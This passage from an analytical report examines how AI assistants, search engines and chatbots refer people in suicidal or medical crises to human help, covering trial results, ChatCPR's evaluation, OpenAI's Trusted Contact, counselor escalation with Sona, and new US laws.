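The extra messages appear to have helped, with roughly one more person reporting contact for every 11 who answered the follow-up. How many people actually used a crisis service is much less certain, because nearly 60% of users never answered and some who did may have reported contact that didn't happen. Among those who had told the app that they weren't in crisis, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service, about the same as everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had denied a real crisis, but some may have given the answer that seemed expected.

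Of the users who weren't very likely to seek help, 53.1% said they just wanted to chat, 42.5% didn't want the police called, and 13.7% didn't have a phone. A phone number alone doesn't help those who just want to chat or don't have a phone.

The Dutch researchers tried the same idea on 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they were not very likely to contact the helpline. Half received a message tailored to their reason for being reluctant, with quotations from counselors and someone who had sought help, and half received standard advice. At the end, each person had to choose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline." Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the other group chose the helpline, so the tailored message didn't increase immediate use. It slightly raised people's own estimates of how likely they were to contact the helpline later.

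The button may have mattered more than the text. A third of the participants who didn't drop out chose the helpline, far above the usual figure of under 10%, even though the trial left out the people keenest to call. Even if nobody who dropped out chose it, the share would still be about 22%. Everyone in the trial had volunteered for a study, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the button. A fair test would be easy to run in an assistant, by ending the reply with a choice the person has to make instead of putting a number in the third paragraph. Clicking the button doesn't mean the person went on to contact the helpline, and because the helpline is anonymous, Van der Burgt and colleagues couldn't check who did.

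Search engines have shown helpline notices for more than a decade. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) analyzed searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the first two, which allowed a comparison. They found no sign that the notices did harm and no significant difference in later searches about suicide. But search logs don't record phone calls, so the study could easily have missed the main benefit, which is people calling the helpline.

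Research on search advertisements suggests that the people who most need a link to help are the least likely to click on it. *Using Google Search Ads to Promote Lethal Means Safety in Military Veterans* reports that searches such as "I want to die" lead to fewer clicks on a prevention ad than searches about loneliness or for help, which matches earlier work. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, people clicked on a helpline ad unusually often, even though the search engine's own helpline banner was probably on the same page. The researchers think this may be because the ad had room to explain that the line was anonymous and open all day. An assistant also has room to explain this.

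### A vetted text in place of the generated one

The safest handover is sometimes to a page that experts have checked. The developer then has to recognize every wording of the question that should lead to that page, which Google found difficult in January 2026.

The Guardian reported that some of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, gave misleading health information. For example, summaries of the normal ranges for liver blood tests didn't account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a person with an abnormal result could conclude that they were healthy. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that Google then stopped showing summaries for two queries about the normal range. Google told The Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context, according to IBTimes UK's *Google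 AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

The Guardian found that "lft reference range," a shorter way of asking about the same liver function tests, could still produce a summary. Several hours after the report came out, none of the tested variations did, according to the news site Storyboard18. But Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, which users could reach with one tap.

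Blocking individual queries has the same weakness as a keyword list. Google also removed a text without replacing it with a vetted one, so the person has to choose among ordinary search results. That may be acceptable for a question about a blood test, but someone whose child has just swallowed drain cleaner needs a specific page or phone number at the top of the screen.

### The case against withholding help

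In a cardiac arrest, an assistant that gives only a phone number could waste time the patient doesn't have. The best argument for letting software do more is ChatCPR, a free and open-source AI agent that coaches bystanders through CPR. Its developers published their evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in May 2026, and UC San Diego describes the work in *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*.

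ChatCPR's developers first tested general models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, on simulated emergencies such as a drowning or a collapsed jogger. A checklist covered basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, and more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. They then built ChatCPR from dispatchers' training materials, correcting particular failures as they went. Finally, they compared ChatCPR's instructions with those that dispatchers gave in 12 publicly available recordings of real 911 calls.

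| | Basic steps | Advanced steps |
|---|---|---|
| General models, simulated calls | 90% | 70% |
| ChatCPR, simulated calls | 100% | 100% |
| Dispatchers, recorded calls | 85% | 63% |
| ChatCPR, recorded calls | 100% | 99% |

The perfect simulated scores aren't surprising, because the developers had designed ChatCPR to fix the failures they saw in such scenarios. The recorded calls were separate, so they are better evidence. ChatCPR did better than the dispatcher in every comparison, and the differences were statistically significant despite the small sample.

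That is a strong result for the wording of instructions, but the comparison left out several harder parts of the job. The dispatchers in all 12 recordings had already started giving instructions, so it didn't test how well ChatCPR recognizes an arrest. Dispatchers often miss arrests because a gasping patient seems to be breathing. The recorded callers also couldn't react to ChatCPR, whereas a live caller might cry, misunderstand or say that the patient is stuck behind a door. Nobody gave chest compressions by following ChatCPR's instructions, so the comparison doesn't show their effect on survival.

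Checklist scoring also favors completeness, which can conflict with speed. In *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, a randomized simulation with untrained university students, a simplified script with short, action-oriented prompts improved some measures of how quickly and accurately people recognized an arrest and began compressions. A dispatcher who skips an advanced step to get a panicking caller started loses a point but may have made the right choice. The next trial should therefore measure the time to first compression and the quality of compressions on a manikin, with callers who can respond to the dispatcher.

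*Large Language Models in Cardiology* describes a test of an older chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, in which the bystander wasn't sure whether the victim was breathing. In 5 of 10 attempts, the chatbot never asked for the address of the emergency. Current models are far better, but someone still has to send an ambulance, however good the chatbot's instructions are.

The assistant should first get the person to call the emergency number and put the phone on speaker. It can then coach compressions until the dispatcher starts giving instructions, and stop so that the bystander isn't following two sets at once. If two people are present, one can call while the other starts compressions. ChatCPR's developers describe it as a complement to dispatchers and want it integrated with existing 911 systems. They also note that nobody has settled how the legal protection for bystanders who attempt resuscitation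 would apply when an AI is coaching them.

The value of generated help depends on whether the person uses it while waiting for an ambulance or instead of calling one. Instructions for chest compressions are meant for use until a crew arrives. The advice that Scott Winters alleges ChatGPT gave him about managing in his recliner made it easier to stay at home instead of calling. Swallowed chemicals are an intermediate case because the right first aid depends on the product, and a poison specialist can usually give the correct instructions within minutes.

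### A message to a friend

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering a handover that doesn't depend on the person picking up the phone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting for adults, which works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, who must accept an invitation within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
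3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or app notification. It gives the general reason and a link to advice on how to talk about suicide, but nothing from the chat itself.

Although an hour is fast for a human review, it is slow for someone who has already decided to act. The warning in the second step may therefore be the most valuable part, because it gives the user a chance to write to the friend first. The friend may also be asleep or at work when the notification arrives. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to helplines and emergency services.

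This happens only if the user has set the feature up, and few people may know it exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporters or to several other users they asked. ChatGPT also didn't mention it to a producer who created a new account in September. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users who are typing and seem to be in serious distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

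It seems better to ask people to name a contact before they are in distress. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues had asked for something similar, a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, was less sure that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people to name a contact if they have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden, she said, and naming a contact means asking someone to take on part of that burden.

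OpenAI could settle some of this by publishing how many users have a contact, how many notifications it sends, and how often the contact reaches the person.

### A professional who gets in touch

The handover that demands the most from the developer is having a trained person contact the user. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) tried this with Sona, a mental health chatbot, in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. Users answered a standard depression questionnaire, and any sign of suicidal thoughts alerted a team of counselors. In the second round, a classifier built on Claude Opus 4.7 also screened the transcript after each conversation. The first counselor to take a case notified the others in the team's chat and phoned the user.

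| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users screened | 624 | 650 |
| Users flagged | 81 | 172 |
| Average time to first attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Users reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

On a separate set of expert-labeled conversations, the classifier flagged all 58 with ongoing suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 with no sign of a crisis. The counselors acted quickly but failed to reach most of the people flagged. When phone calls failed in the first round, the team emailed crisis resources to 56 people, and two replied.

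In the first round, 48 of the 56 people who didn't answer had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, Sona, and together they had 444. The app therefore had hundreds of further chances to offer them human help, though their continued use doesn't mean they were safe. In the second round, the counselors also sent text messages, which accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. A separate trial should test a live transfer into a crisis line's own text chat while the person is still typing. This would avoid both the wait and the unexpected call, and it would suit the many Koko users who only wanted to chat.

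Staffing is a serious obstacle. Sona's counselors worked around the clock on weekdays in July, but 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. According to NPR, more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. A million half-hour calls would take 500,000 hours a week, or about 12,500 full-time staff, not counting repeat attempts and unanswered calls. A large company could afford this, but hiring that many trained counselors might take them away from existing crisis lines.

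### When the help is unwelcome

In one of the 71 risk assessments that Sona's counselors completed in the second round, the person was having suicidal thoughts at the time. The team had tried to reach this person a month earlier by phone, email and text without success. This time the person ignored the phone but answered texts, and described concrete plans. They declined to make a safety plan, and the counselor couldn't reach their emergency contact. The counselor called the county crisis service, which worked with the local police, and officers visited the person. The person denied any intention to die, received information about local services, and was not taken to hospital.

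The counselor had a disclosed plan and no other way to check, so the decision is hard to fault. But nobody knows whether the visit protected this person or discouraged them from speaking up next time. More than two in five reluctant Koko users didn't want the police called, so a system that sends officers readily could drive people away long before any emergency. The Allegheny County findings on involuntary hospitalization are another reason to send officers only when a person has described an imminent danger and every gentler approach has failed.

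Surprise makes outreach more intrusive. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven users who had triggered an alert. The users generally appreciated the contact, but several hadn't expected it, even though the app had told them someone might call. One didn't like giving emergency contacts' phone numbers to a stranger who had called without warning. Another wanted a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, to explain that "we might call you if we think it's necessary." People who had ignored or resented the calls were presumably less likely to agree to an hour-long interview, so these seven may view the calls more favorably than most users who received them.

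Privacy limits what each form of handover can do. Giving someone a helpline number reveals nothing about them, and the anonymity that encourages people to use the Dutch helpline also prevents anyone from checking on them afterwards. Trusted Contact doesn't show the friend the conversation, but OpenAI's reviewers can see it. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through, so some friends will be told of a crisis that didn't exist. Adults choose that friend and can remove them at any time, but alerts about teenagers go to the linked parent or guardian, who may be part of the problem.

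### What the law requires

The first US laws require little more than a referral. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. As part of it, they must show users who express suicidal thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many notices they issued.

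New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and expressions of self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis services when they detect either.

Both laws call for a number or a link, in the terms of the table at the start of this section. As enacted, neither requires the operator to check whether anyone used it. California's annual count will be of notices displayed, not of people who reached a counselor, so an operator whose detector fires constantly would report a higher count than one whose users actually call. The crisis protocols also cover only suicide and self-harm, so a companion chatbot could mishandle a question about chest pain or a swallowed chemical without breaking these rules.

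In the United Kingdom, the helpline charity Samaritans wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to publish guidance specifically on chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* also calls for easier access to National Health Service care, because long waits are one reason people turn to chatbots for support.
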